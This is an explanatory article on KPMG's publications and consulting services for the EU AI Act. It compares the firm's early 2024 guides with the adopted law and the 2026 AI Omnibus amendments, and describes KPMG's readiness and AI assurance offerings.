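# KPMG's publications and services on the EU AI Act

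## What the AI Act requires and who KPMG is

KPMG, one of the world's four largest accounting and consulting networks, publishes guides and web articles on how companies can comply with the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It also sells services to help them comply. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages that run until August 2028. KPMG published its first guides to the Act in early 2024, before the final text was public, and by 2026 it was selling assessments of clients' AI systems as well as advice.

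There is a market for this work because the law is hard for outsiders to understand. It has 113 numbered articles and fourteen annexes, and a company's duties depend on what each of its AI systems does and whether the company built the system or only uses it. In July 2026 an amending law, the AI Omnibus, changed many of the dates and some of the rules, so a guide that was accurate in 2024 may now be out of date.

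### The KPMG network

KPMG is a network of separate companies that share a name. Each country has its own member firm, which signs contracts with clients and is responsible for its own work. KPMG International, the body at the centre of the network, does not serve clients.

The Swiss edition of KPMG's *Decoding the EU AI Act* (2024) shows how the two fit together. KPMG International entities own the copyright, and the introduction quotes two KPMG International executives, David Rowlands, its Global AI Leader, and Laurent Gobbi, its Global Trusted AI Leader. ("Trusted AI" is KPMG's name for its own AI principles and controls.) A page footer states that "KPMG International entities provide no services to clients." The cover, however, carries the name of KPMG Switzerland and directs readers to the Swiss firm's digital trust and cyber security pages, so a reader who wants help would hire the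 Swiss firm.

KPMG's national firms can adapt a shared text and decide which services to sell alongside it. A service offered in one country may not be available in another, and a sentence in a national guide may come from the international text.

The AI Act applies to companies outside the EU as well, so a Swiss firm has reason to publish a guide to it. The Act covers any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and any company whose AI systems produce output that people in the EU use. A Zurich software company that sells AI systems to customers in Munich, for example, has to comply.

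### Four levels of risk

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, shares enforcement of the AI Act with national authorities. Its overview page, *AI Act*, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The top level now consists of nine practices that the law bans, such as social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour or character and treats them worse as a result.

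High-risk systems come next. They are legal but heavily regulated, and a standard example is software that sorts job applicants' CVs. Below them are limited-risk systems such as chatbots, whose users must be told that they are dealing with a machine. Most other software, such as spam filters, is minimal-risk and has no duties specific to that level. However, every company that provides or professionally uses AI, even minimal-risk AI, must take steps to develop its staff's AI literacy, meaning their ability to understand and use such systems sensibly.

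The risk level depends mostly on how a system is used, and much less on its technology. The Act barely regulates a language model used to draft advertising copy, but it closely regulates the same model when it is used to rank job applicants. Advisers, including KPMG, therefore usually tell clients to begin by listing every AI system they have and what each one is for.

An AI system can become high-risk in two ways. The first is through Annex I, which lists EU product safety laws on goods such as medical devices and toys. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety check. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery. The second way is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as hiring, exam scoring, credit scoring and law enforcement.

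Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Before such a system goes on the market, it must also pass a conformity assessment, which the Act defines as the process of demonstrating that the system meets these requirements. Who carries out the assessment depends on the type of system.

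### Providers and deployers

The Act places most of the burden on the provider. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows these definitions with the 2026 changes marked. KPMG's early guides mostly call the deployer a "user", as drafts of the Act did.

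If a bank buys a credit-scoring tool from a software company, the software company is the provider and must get the tool through its conformity assessment. The bank is the deployer and has fewer duties, mainly to follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the tool and monitor how it performs. If the bank builds the tool itself for its own lending, it is both provider and deployer, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supply "for own use". In its 2024 guide, KPMG warned that one organisation can hold both roles, which was useful because a bank that has never sold software may not think of itself as a provider.

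The Act does not apply to systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, or to AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also does not cover research and testing done before a system's release, except testing in real-world conditions.

### General-purpose AI models

The four levels apply to AI systems, meaning finished tools with some purpose. They fit poorly with the large models underlying many of those tools, because these models can do many tasks, such as writing, translating and programming, and other companies build them into their own products. The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models.

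According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is likely to count as general-purpose if it can generate language, or generate images or video from text, and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The provider of such a model must, among other things, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training, according to the Commission's guidelines on these models (European Commission, 2025).

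Stricter rules apply to GPAI models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most advanced models. A model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that it belongs there. Capabilities are difficult to measure, so the law, in the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower threshold. Providers of these models must notify the Commission and take steps to keep the models safe and secure, even if they release them as open source.

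According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a provider can challenge the presumption by arguing from the model's actual capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, despite the size of its training run. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can move the threshold as training methods improve.

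Few of KPMG's clients train models on this scale. Far more build products on someone else's model or use such products, so the rules on AI systems matter more to them.

### Fines

Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) lists the Act's three levels of fines. A company that engages in a banned practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. Breaches of most other duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent. Giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a request carries a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 percent. Deployers can be fined as well as providers, because the middle level covers breaches of deployers' duties and of the transparency rules, according to the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*.

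For a large company, the maximum fine is either a fixed amount or a percentage of turnover, whichever is higher. At the top and middle levels, the percentage gives the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million, and a bank with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million for a banned practice. These maximums are a poor guide to what a typical offender would pay, because the Act requires fines to be proportionate.

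Smaller companies get the lower figure instead. The AI Omnibus extended part of this relief to "small mid-caps", a new category for companies that are too large to count as small or medium-sized enterprises but have fewer than 750 employees and fall within certain financial limits. They get the lower figure at the middle and bottom levels, but not for fines for banned practices.

Under a separate rule for general-purpose AI (GPAI) providers, *Article 101* of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

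### Dates, before and after the AI Omnibus

The Act applies in stages, and the AI Omnibus changed part of the timetable. The amended dates below come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which is the Omnibus as published in the Official Journal, and from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* gives the original dates, reproducing the article as the EU first adopted it.

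| Rules | Original date | Date as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on the first eight practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties of GPAI providers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement powers over GPAI models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| New bans on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
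| Marking of AI output by generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems under Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

As of December 2026, everything in the table applies except the rules for high-risk systems. But providers of GPAI models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*. KPMG's 2024 guide, which had to forecast the dates from a provisional political deal, put most of the original ones some months too early.

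Advisers still get details wrong now that the text is final. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026) gives the right deadline for marking AI output but describes the extra time as three months instead of the four in the Official Journal. The error is harmless here, but it is a reason to check any adviser's summary against the law.

### Why the high-risk dates moved

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for Annex III systems would have started to apply.

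The legislators gave two main reasons for the delay. One was that the technical standards were late. The Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, for example, but European standards bodies write much of the engineering detail. Following their standards gives a provider a recognised way to show that it complies. Without them, the provider has to work out for itself what would satisfy a regulator, and may have to redo the work once the standards arrive.

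The other reason was that member states were late in setting up their national authorities. Some of these authorities police the market. Others approve the outside bodies that certain providers need for a conformity assessment, so a delay there could leave a provider legally required to pass an assessment that nobody was qualified to carry out. The European Union concluded that the added costs of keeping the 2026 date would have outweighed the benefits. The new dates apply whether or not the standards are finished. If the standards are late again, companies will face the same problem in 2027 unless the EU amends the law a second time.

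The postponement left the core duties for high-risk systems largely unchanged, but the Omnibus changed which systems count as high-risk. It narrowed the definition of a safety component, so an AI feature that only adds convenience or improves a product's performance does not make the product high-risk unless its failure would endanger someone. It also took machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's separate machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

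The AI Act originally required companies to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but it now requires them only to take measures to support its development. This matters for firms that sell training, since a client can no longer fail to meet the duty merely because its employees did not reach some level of knowledge.

Enforcement became more centralised. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models, is now also exclusively responsible for overseeing many AI systems whose provider is in the same corporate group as the underlying model's developer, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. It has the same responsibility for AI built into the very largest online platforms and search engines.

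If a company lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules do not apply to that system until its design changes significantly. The Omnibus makes clear that this exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, including units sold later. The later dates widen the exemption considerably, since a hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could stay outside the high-risk rules for years if its provider makes no significant design changes. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

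## The explainers of early 2024

EU legislators reached a provisional deal on the AI Act on 8 December 2023, before finishing the legal text. They announced the main points in press releases, and an unofficial draft leaked in January 2024. Within weeks, KPMG firms in several countries were publishing explainers for companies that wanted to know what was coming. The final law was not yet available, so the explainers relied on the Commission's 2021 proposal, the press releases or the leaked draft, and many of their mistakes stem from the source they used.

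### What KPMG published

KPMG Ireland's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) was among the first explainers. It answers ten questions for businesses and appeared in January 2024, although its imprint is dated "January 2023". The firm warned in a footnote that the final text was not available and that it had relied on the 2021 proposal, later updates and the December 2023 deal. The advice is brief and practical. For example, the paper advises anyone buying a company to check whether the target uses prohibited or high-risk AI.

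KPMG Ireland made two errors about the fundamental rights impact assessment, a study of how a system could affect people's rights, done before the system goes into use. It said that every high-risk system needs one, and it listed the assessment among the provider's tasks. The Act requires the assessment only from some deployers, not from providers.

KPMG Ireland's *The EU AI Act* (February 2024) is based on the leaked draft and is closer to the adopted law. For instance, it covers an employer's duty to tell workers about high-risk AI, which the network's longer guide leaves out. But it also states that providers must test high-risk systems in real-world conditions, when the Act only allows such tests and sets safeguards for them. Its list of banned practices includes all biometric categorisation, although the Act bans only systems that infer sensitive traits such as race or political opinions,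 and it omits the ban on predicting crimes from a person's profile.

*Decoding the EU AI Act* is the fullest of the early guides. Fourteen specialists from seven countries contributed to KPMG's UK edition, dated March 2024, and KPMG's Swiss edition has nearly the same text. The UK firm added a box on British AI policy and changed the spelling to British, wrongly turning "horizon" into "horison". KPMG's US edition shares the title and some of the advice but is shorter and cruder. It calls the limited-risk level "medium risk", takes its main definition of AI from the 2021 proposal, and gives no amounts for fines.

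KPMG's German firm updated only part of the shared text. Its edition reports that Parliament passed the Act in March 2024 and that the Act would enter into force in April, but later repeats the old statements that the text was unavailable and still awaited Parliament's vote. On its web page for the guide, the firm wrote that the Act had been in force since March 2024, although it did not enter into force until 1 August 2024.

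KPMG Law Germany's *AI Act* (2024) has a similar problem. The article is dated 16 July 2024, and the firm has since updated it for the AI Omnibus, but parts of it must be older. They cite Articles 52 and 52a, draft numbers that became Articles 50 and 51, and tell companies what to do "once the AI Act is finally enacted". The article also describes general-purpose AI (GPAI) models as a kind of limited-risk system, although the Act regulates them separately.

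### The risk pyramid

In *Decoding*, KPMG drew the Act's four risk levels as a pyramid, which works well as a sketch of the law. The pyramid limits the ban on social scoring to public authorities, as the 2021 proposal did. The fuller list that follows has no such limit, and its eight bans correspond to the eight the EU adopted.

KPMG's guide marked the lowest risk level "No obligations" and listed AI literacy programmes among its mid- to long-term actions. But the Act's AI literacy duty covers even minimal-risk systems and took effect with the first bans on 2 February 2025, as KPMG Law Germany notes. The guide's short-term actions included some staff training, so a company that followed them would have made a start on AI literacy.

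The list of high-risk uses is less reliable. KPMG counted cars and aircraft among the products whose AI falls under the high-risk rules. The Act classifies some AI in them as high-risk, but it leaves nearly all the requirements to the EU's vehicle and aviation laws. The signed text of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes such systems as "for most purposes, not directly subject" to the Act.

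KPMG also classed emotion recognition as limited risk, where the main duty is to tell people about it. The adopted Act also treats it as high-risk, except for the uses it bans. Two of the guide's high-risk examples, software that detects deepfakes for the police and software that checks travel documents at the border, come from the 2021 proposal and are not in the final list.

More seriously, *Decoding* omits the exceptions. A system in a sensitive area such as hiring can avoid high-risk status if it poses no significant risk and meets one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or does preparatory work for an assessment. KPMG Ireland had set out these conditions in February but left out an important limit. A system that profiles people, meaning that it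 evaluates them automatically from their personal data, is always high-risk if it serves one of the uses in Annex III.

KPMG then claimed, without citing a source, that most organisations use high-risk systems, and gave recruitment software as its example. The survey figures elsewhere in the guide cover AI in general, and recruitment software counts as high-risk only if it uses AI for something like filtering or evaluating applicants. The claim may be true of large employers, but a firm that sells compliance help should have evidence for it.

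### Duties for high-risk systems

KPMG listed providers' duties as risk management, data quality control, technical documentation, logging, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before selling the system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules. Afterwards, the provider must monitor the system and report serious incidents. This outline agrees with the adopted law. KPMG also explained some of what the law means in practice. Risk assessments, for example, have to be "living documents" that the provider keeps revising.

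The guide is wrong about what logs must contain. KPMG wrote that "Minimum logging must include usage, data and personnel identification", as if this applied to every high-risk system. Article 12 of the Act does require every high-risk system to be able to record events automatically, so that people can later trace what happened. But it prescribes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that recognise faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, what input produced a match and who checked the result. A hiring tool must also have logs, but Article 12 does not require them to include these details. The Omnibus did not change Article 12, so the mismatch does not come from a later change in the law.

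KPMG also told providers to leave sensitive personal data out of their datasets unless they need it to prevent discrimination. The restriction on such data comes mainly from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to use the data, under strict safeguards, to find and correct bias. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council extended this permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models.

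### General-purpose AI and foundation models

The 2021 proposal did not define general-purpose AI (GPAI), so KPMG had to base this part on newer material. It distinguished GPAI systems, such as ChatGPT, from the foundation models they run on, such as GPT-4. Providers of GPAI systems would have to write technical documentation, comply with copyright law and give information on training data. Providers of the most powerful foundation models would also have to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, attack the models to find weaknesses, report serious incidents, and ensure cybersecurity and energy efficiency.

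KPMG explained well why these models have their own rules. A company that builds a product on another company's model has little control over that model and can seldom demand much from a far larger supplier. The Act therefore requires the model's provider to meet some of the obligations.

The adopted Act drops the term "foundation model" and attaches these duties to GPAI models instead. KPMG's definition of GPAI was also too wide. It covered systems with "generally applicable functions" such as speech recognition, so an ordinary dictation program might count. The Act defines a GPAI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, a definition that KPMG Ireland had already reproduced in February. *Decoding* also omits the computing threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so its readers could not tell which models were powerful enough for the stricter rules.

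Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk, covers everything on KPMG's list except the energy efficiency duty, which does not exist. The Act's only energy requirement for GPAI providers is to document how much energy a model consumes. Parliament's press release on the December deal, which KPMG cites for other points, announced a duty to report on energy efficiency, and KPMG seems to have left out the reporting part.

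KPMG mentioned open-source software only in brackets, as part of the exemption for research and testing before release. The Act has a separate exemption for open-source AI systems, but Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that it does not cover high-risk systems, banned practices or systems with transparency duties. An open-source tool for ranking job applicants is therefore still high-risk.

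### The action plan

KPMG's guide advises companies to start with a task force of legal, privacy, data science, risk management and procurement staff. The task force should identify the company's AI systems and sort them by risk level. The guide then sets out thirteen short-term actions in three groups.

The governance actions come first. The company writes a policy for classifying its systems, sets standards for developing and running them, improves its handling of data, and tells customers and partners what it expects of them. KPMG suggested basing the classification policy on the reasons behind the Act's lists, because the EU might add to them. This was good advice, since the Omnibus later banned AI that generates certain kinds of sexual images, and a company that had already asked how its image generator could harm people would have had less to do.

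Next the company completes the inventory and works out what it has to fix by comparing each system with the legal requirements, which KPMG calls a gap analysis. A lender might discover, for example, that nobody has written a risk assessment for its credit-scoring system. The company also tests whether its systems work as intended and reviews its suppliers. If it builds on another firm's model, it should find out what technical documentation it will get.

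KPMG predicted that model suppliers would tighten their terms of use to keep customers away from risky applications. The Act gives suppliers a reason to do so, because the original provider of an AI system must normally help a company that turns it into a high-risk one. Under the rule as the European Parliament and Council reworded it in 2026, the provider is exempt from this duty if it has "clearly specified" that customers may not make that change.

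The remaining short-term actions are to automate the management of AI systems, keep proper records, train employees and revise the terms offered to consumers. For the longer term, KPMG recommended that companies conduct regular audits, set up a dedicated team for AI ethics and governance, and take part in policy discussions.

The order is sensible, since a company cannot find gaps in systems it does not know it has. But KPMG did not separate providers' tasks from deployers' tasks, so a company that only buys AI could easily budget for technical documentation it does not have to write. KPMG also recommended automated tools in five of the thirteen actions. It claimed, again without evidence, that automated threat detection and analysis could "drastically reduce the effort" of testing and documentation. Such software detects attacks, which are a small part of what the provider of a hiring tool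 has to test for.

The plan also contains a mistake. KPMG wrote that systems with "minimal, high, or unacceptable" risk might require significant changes, but it must have meant "limited" instead of "minimal". As written, the list includes spam filters and omits chatbots.

### Dates and fines

*Decoding* mostly gave calendar dates, while KPMG Ireland gave waiting periods that would start when the Act entered into force. Waiting periods were safer because nobody yet knew when that would be.

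| Rules | *Decoding*, UK edition | KPMG Ireland, February 2024 | Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans | Late 2024 | 6 months | 2 February 2025 |
| GPAI | "Early 2025" and "mid 2025" | 12 months | 2 August 2025 |
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | First half of 2026 | 24 months | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk products (Annex I) | Spring 2026 | 36 months | 2 August 2027 |

*Decoding* gives two GPAI dates, an earlier one in the summary and a later, nearly correct one in a timeline. Most of its other errors are only a few months, because the Act entered into force later than KPMG expected. The exception is AI in regulated products, where KPMG missed an extra year of preparation time. KPMG's US edition states the deadlines as waiting periods but also misses the extra year.

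The periods KPMG Ireland gave all matched the Act as adopted. The high-risk ones are out of date only because the EU postponed those rules in 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the postponement the most consequential change in the Omnibus.

In *Decoding*, KPMG put the lowest level of fines at €7.5 million or 1.5 percent of turnover, citing Parliament's press release. The adopted Act uses 1 percent instead, which lowers the maximum fine at this level from €30 million to €20 million for a company with a turnover of €2 billion.

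KPMG did warn that "the final text of the regulations is not yet available". That is a fair defence for the fine it quoted, which came from an official announcement. It is a weaker defence for leaving out the exceptions and misplacing the biometric systems, because KPMG Ireland had read the leaked draft and published better answers on both a month before the UK edition came out.

### A hiring tool under the guide and under the law

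Suppose a private furniture maker buys a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. KPMG's guide classes this as a high-risk system, with "automated recruitment and application triage" among its examples. The tool is also high-risk under the law itself, because Annex III includes hiring. The exceptions might cover a tool that only converts CVs into a standard format, but they cannot cover this one because it profiles candidates to rank them.

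The furniture maker is the deployer, or "user" in some parts of the guide, and the software company is the provider. The furniture maker would become the provider of a high-risk system, with the much longer list of duties, if it put its own name on the tool or set up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants.

KPMG listed ten duties for deployers, and most apply here. The furniture maker must assign trained people to oversee the tool, make sure the data it enters are relevant, keep the logs and report serious incidents to the provider. It does not have to register its use of the tool, as KPMG correctly said, because only public authorities and EU bodies register as deployers.

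Other items on the list would mislead the company. KPMG wrote that deployers must suspend a system "in case of national-level risks", a condition that is not in the Act. A manager might conclude that the company can keep using a tool that unfairly rejects older applicants, since the harm affects only one employer. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), written after the law was final, tells deployers to inform the relevant parties and suspend use if there is a risk. KPMG also wrote that deployers must verify that the system complies with the Act, a duty the law gives to importers and distributors.

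The guide mentions that deployers must inform the people on whom they use high-risk AI, here the candidates. It omits a separate rule, set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*, that employers must inform affected workers and workers' representatives before using a high-risk system at work. That rule would matter if the furniture maker's own staff applied for internal vacancies through the tool.

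A rejected candidate may also have a right to an explanation. According to *Deployer obligations*, a page by Austria's broadcasting and telecoms regulator, RTR, this right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The company would then have to explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision.

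The guide and the law differ most on the fundamental rights impact assessment. KPMG's list puts it first and reads as if every deployer of a high-risk system must carry one out. The European Commission's *Article 27* limits the duty to two groups, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #6* explains. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services need an assessment for Annex III systems, except those used in critical infrastructure. Any other deployer needs one only for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance.

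The furniture maker is in neither group, so it does not need the assessment. A private hospital with the same hiring tool probably does. Recital 96, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists healthcare as a public service that private organisations can provide, and the duty covers their hiring as well as their treatment of patients. KPMG introduced its list with a sentence naming public bodies, banks, insurers, hospitals and schools. It had probably seen some version of the rule and mistaken the limits on who must comply for examples.

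The Omnibus did not change who must carry out the assessment, but it let deployers reuse parts of the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky uses of personal data. The furniture maker will probably need the GDPR assessment for its hiring tool, and KPMG was right to list it separately.

Under the guide's timeline, the furniture maker would have had to comply by spring 2026. The adopted law gave it until 2 August 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* now lists 2 December 2027 for deployers of Annex III systems. If the tool is on the market before then, the exemption for existing systems could postpone the duties further. The furniture maker's AI literacy duty already applies.

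## Readiness and assurance as a business, 2024 to 2026

In its action plan of March 2024, KPMG told companies to list their AI systems, compare them with the law and fix whatever fell short. Two months later it was offering readiness services to help with that work. By 2025, KPMG firms were also selling AI assurance, in which they assess a client's AI systems, or how the client manages them, and report what they find. The AI Act requires an outside assessment for only some high-risk systems, so many clients buy assurance by choice.

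### The EU AI Hub

KPMG's Irish firm opened the EU AI Hub in Dublin in May 2024 with Microsoft and Cranium, an American company that makes AI security software. The firm offered the service to outside customers as well as existing clients, according to Bloomberg Law's *KPMG, Microsoft Eye Market for Company Compliance With EU AI Act* (2024). The Irish Times reported at the time that the EU Council still had to approve the Act before it could become law.

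A client of the Hub first establishes its "maturity", meaning which AI policies and controls it already has. It then makes an inventory of its AI systems, assesses their risks against the Act and fixes whatever does not comply. After that it watches for changes that bring new duties. For example, a bank that extends a customer service chatbot to score loan applicants as well has a new high-risk system.

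Cranium's software does the technical part. It records an "AI bill of materials", which lists the components of an AI system, such as models and datasets, and it produces risk reports and a gap analysis. In the press release from Cranium (2024), chief executive Jonathan Dambrot said that the software compares systems with "our own EU AI Act framework". In KPMG's version of his statement, the comparison is with "the EU AI Act and other international AI frameworks". The first version is more exact, because somebody has to turn a law into a checklist before software can use it. The gap analysis is only as good as that checklist. A list of components also cannot determine a system's risk level, which depends mostly on how the company uses the system.

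Daniel Christman, Cranium's director of AI programs, told Jackson (2024) in *How to Prepare Your Business for the EU AI Act* that companies find it hard to list all their AI because some of it is inside products they buy from others. He did not know how long a client would need to reach compliance. He said advice alone would cost little or nothing, and the price would rise with the amount of consulting and software.

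Neither KPMG's announcement nor Cranium's mentions that Cranium began as part of KPMG. An advertising feature for KPMG in The Irish Times does, calling Cranium a "specialist software spin-out from KPMG". KPMG's 2024 guide had recommended automated tools, and a client choosing one would want to know about the connection. The newspaper labelled the feature as paid content, its newsroom had no part in it, and much of the text repeats KPMG's announcement, so it is not independent coverage.

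KPMG also promised 200 jobs at the Hub within three years, by May 2027, in AI, risk, regulatory services and cyber security.

### AI Trust and the Trusted AI framework

In May 2025 KPMG launched AI Trust, a suite of services combined with software from ServiceNow, whose products automate office workflows. SecurityBrief's *KPMG launches AI Trust suite to aid risk & compliance efforts* describes the main functions. When someone at a client company proposes a new AI tool, an intake evaluation sorts it by risk. The client adds the tool to a central inventory, applies its policies and controls there, and validates the tool before launch. The software then keeps checking which regulations apply.

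The inventory stays current, which is an advantage over a one-off project. When the AI Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component in 2026, a manufacturer with a good inventory could look up which of its AI features might no longer be high-risk. The client gets working software and advice, while an independent opinion on its AI systems is a separate service.

KPMG's *AI Trust* (2025), a leaflet published that October, lists eight services under the AI Trust name, including inventories, compliance advice, security and assurance. The suite covers several sets of rules, including the AI Act. KPMG's *Drive organizational value with confidence* (2025), a brochure from the US firm, offers help with "applicable regulations such as the EU AI Act, DSA and ISO 42001". The DSA is the EU's law on online platforms. ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary international standard for how an organisation manages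 AI, not a regulation.

The US firm also sells a matrix of controls, which are routine safeguards such as a review of training data before release. KPMG has matched each control to the AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001, Microsoft's principles for responsible AI and the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency. This saves work for a company that has to satisfy several of them at once. But a control that covers the same subject as the Act may not meet every detail of the law, so the client still has to check the Act's wording.

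KPMG bases these services on its Trusted AI framework, which has three principles and ten pillars. The principles are that AI should be values-led, human-centric and trustworthy. In the 2025 leaflet, the pillars are accountability, data integrity, explainability, fairness, privacy, reliability, safety, security, sustainability and transparency.

KPMG's Swiss firm lists a different set of ten pillars in *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (2026). The Swiss list includes ethical alignment, technical robustness, human oversight and inclusiveness instead of the leaflet's data integrity, fairness, reliability and safety. The difference matters because KPMG also uses the framework to assess clients. Human oversight, which is legally required for high-risk systems, is a pillar only in the Swiss version.

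### What the assurance services examine

In accounting, assurance means that a practitioner examines something against stated criteria and reports a conclusion that others can rely on. KPMG's *Building trust into AI and AI agents from day one* defines AI assurance as testing, examining evidence and reporting on "management process controls and claims regarding responsible use" of AI. Under this definition, KPMG could report that a company follows its procedure for checking a hiring tool for bias, even if KPMG has not determined whether the tool is biased.

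KPMG's national firms offer different services under the same name. The US firm announced its services in September 2025 (Bramwell, 2025, *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*). The Singapore firm launched its services in May 2026 (KPMG, 2026). KPMG in the Netherlands and KPMG in the UK describe their services on their web pages.

| KPMG firm | What it examines | Criteria it names | What the client receives | Role of the AI Act |
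|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AI models, controls, and system changes that affect financial reporting | SOC, FedRAMP, SWIFT, HITRUST "and more" | Risk assessments, test results or a formal attestation | Not named |
| Netherlands | How an organisation manages AI, or a single system | Trusted AI framework, AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 | Audit findings | A criterion |
| United Kingdom | Governance, controls and oversight | KPMG's Trusted AI Risk and Control Framework | Independent assurance and help with stronger controls | Not named |
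| Singapore | Governance, AI systems, regulatory compliance and security | AI Act, NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001, Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework | An assessment plus advice on what to do next | A criterion and a selling point |

The standards in the American offer deal largely with security and internal controls. FedRAMP, for instance, is the US government's security programme for cloud services. A client could therefore obtain an attestation from KPMG's US firm without anyone checking the client's AI against the AI Act. In the UK, KPMG assesses clients against a framework it wrote itself, so a client's customers would need to know what the framework contains to judge how much a good result means.

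KPMG's Dutch firm explains its method best. It agrees with the client on what to assess, chooses the criteria and tests, then carries out the audit and reports. For a tool that ranks job applicants, the question might be whether it treats older candidates fairly, and the auditors could compare the scores of similar candidates of different ages. KPMG limits the work to the risks it thinks matter most, which keeps the cost down. A good result therefore covers only the questions agreed at the start, so it helps to read the report's scope before its conclusion.

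KPMG's Trusted AI Assurance service in Singapore applies the AI Act most directly. KPMG says it can establish whether a particular system meets the requirements for use in the EU, or what the client would have to change. It assesses the organisation and its AI systems separately, because a company with sensible policies may still run a poor system. KPMG describes the service as "not a certification exercise or a compliance checklist".

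KPMG was less careful about the law in its launch announcement. It wrote that the Act creates expectations for any organisation "handling the data of European citizens", but whether the Act applies depends on where companies market AI systems and where people use their output. KPMG also wrote, two months before the EU postponed the high-risk rules, that the Act was moving "into full enforcement".

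### Doubts about AI audits

The other large accounting networks, Deloitte, EY and PwC, told the Financial Times that they were also preparing AI assurance services (Kissin, 2025, *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products*). They hoped their reputations in financial auditing would help them win the work. Unlike financial audits, AI assurance does not follow common standards, so the depth of the checks varies greatly. Some of what companies buy as assurance is light advice or a check against a single law.

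EY's UK technology risk leader, Pragasen Morgan, told Kissin that none of the four networks was ready to give complete assurance of an AI model. Models change as they take in new data, he said, and do not always react the same way to the same situation. An auditor could also face large claims for damages if a product failed after passing. KPMG's US firm launched its services less than four months later. The launch is consistent with Morgan's view, because an assessment of controls or of a model's accuracy on certain tests provides much less than complete assurance.

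KPMG's Singapore firm wrote in *6 key challenges of auditing AI* (2025) that the inner workings of AI systems are hard to understand, which complicates auditing them and holding them accountable. An auditor can still compare a system's outputs with its inputs. KPMG's Swiss firm offers such tests with LatticeFlow, a company that specialises in checking AI models, as well as tests that examine a model's internals.

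KPMG has also had trouble with its own fact-checking. GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, examined a KPMG report on AI with 45 citations. About half of the claims tied to those citations appeared to be false or misattributed, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*. The report was not an assurance engagement, but assurance clients pay for careful checking of evidence.

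### When the law requires an outside assessor

Article 43 of the AI Act determines who carries out the conformity assessment of a high-risk system. In some cases this must be a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has appointed to assess products under EU law. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) sets out which procedure applies to which system. Its four authors work at Germany's national accreditation body, which checks the competence of such assessors.

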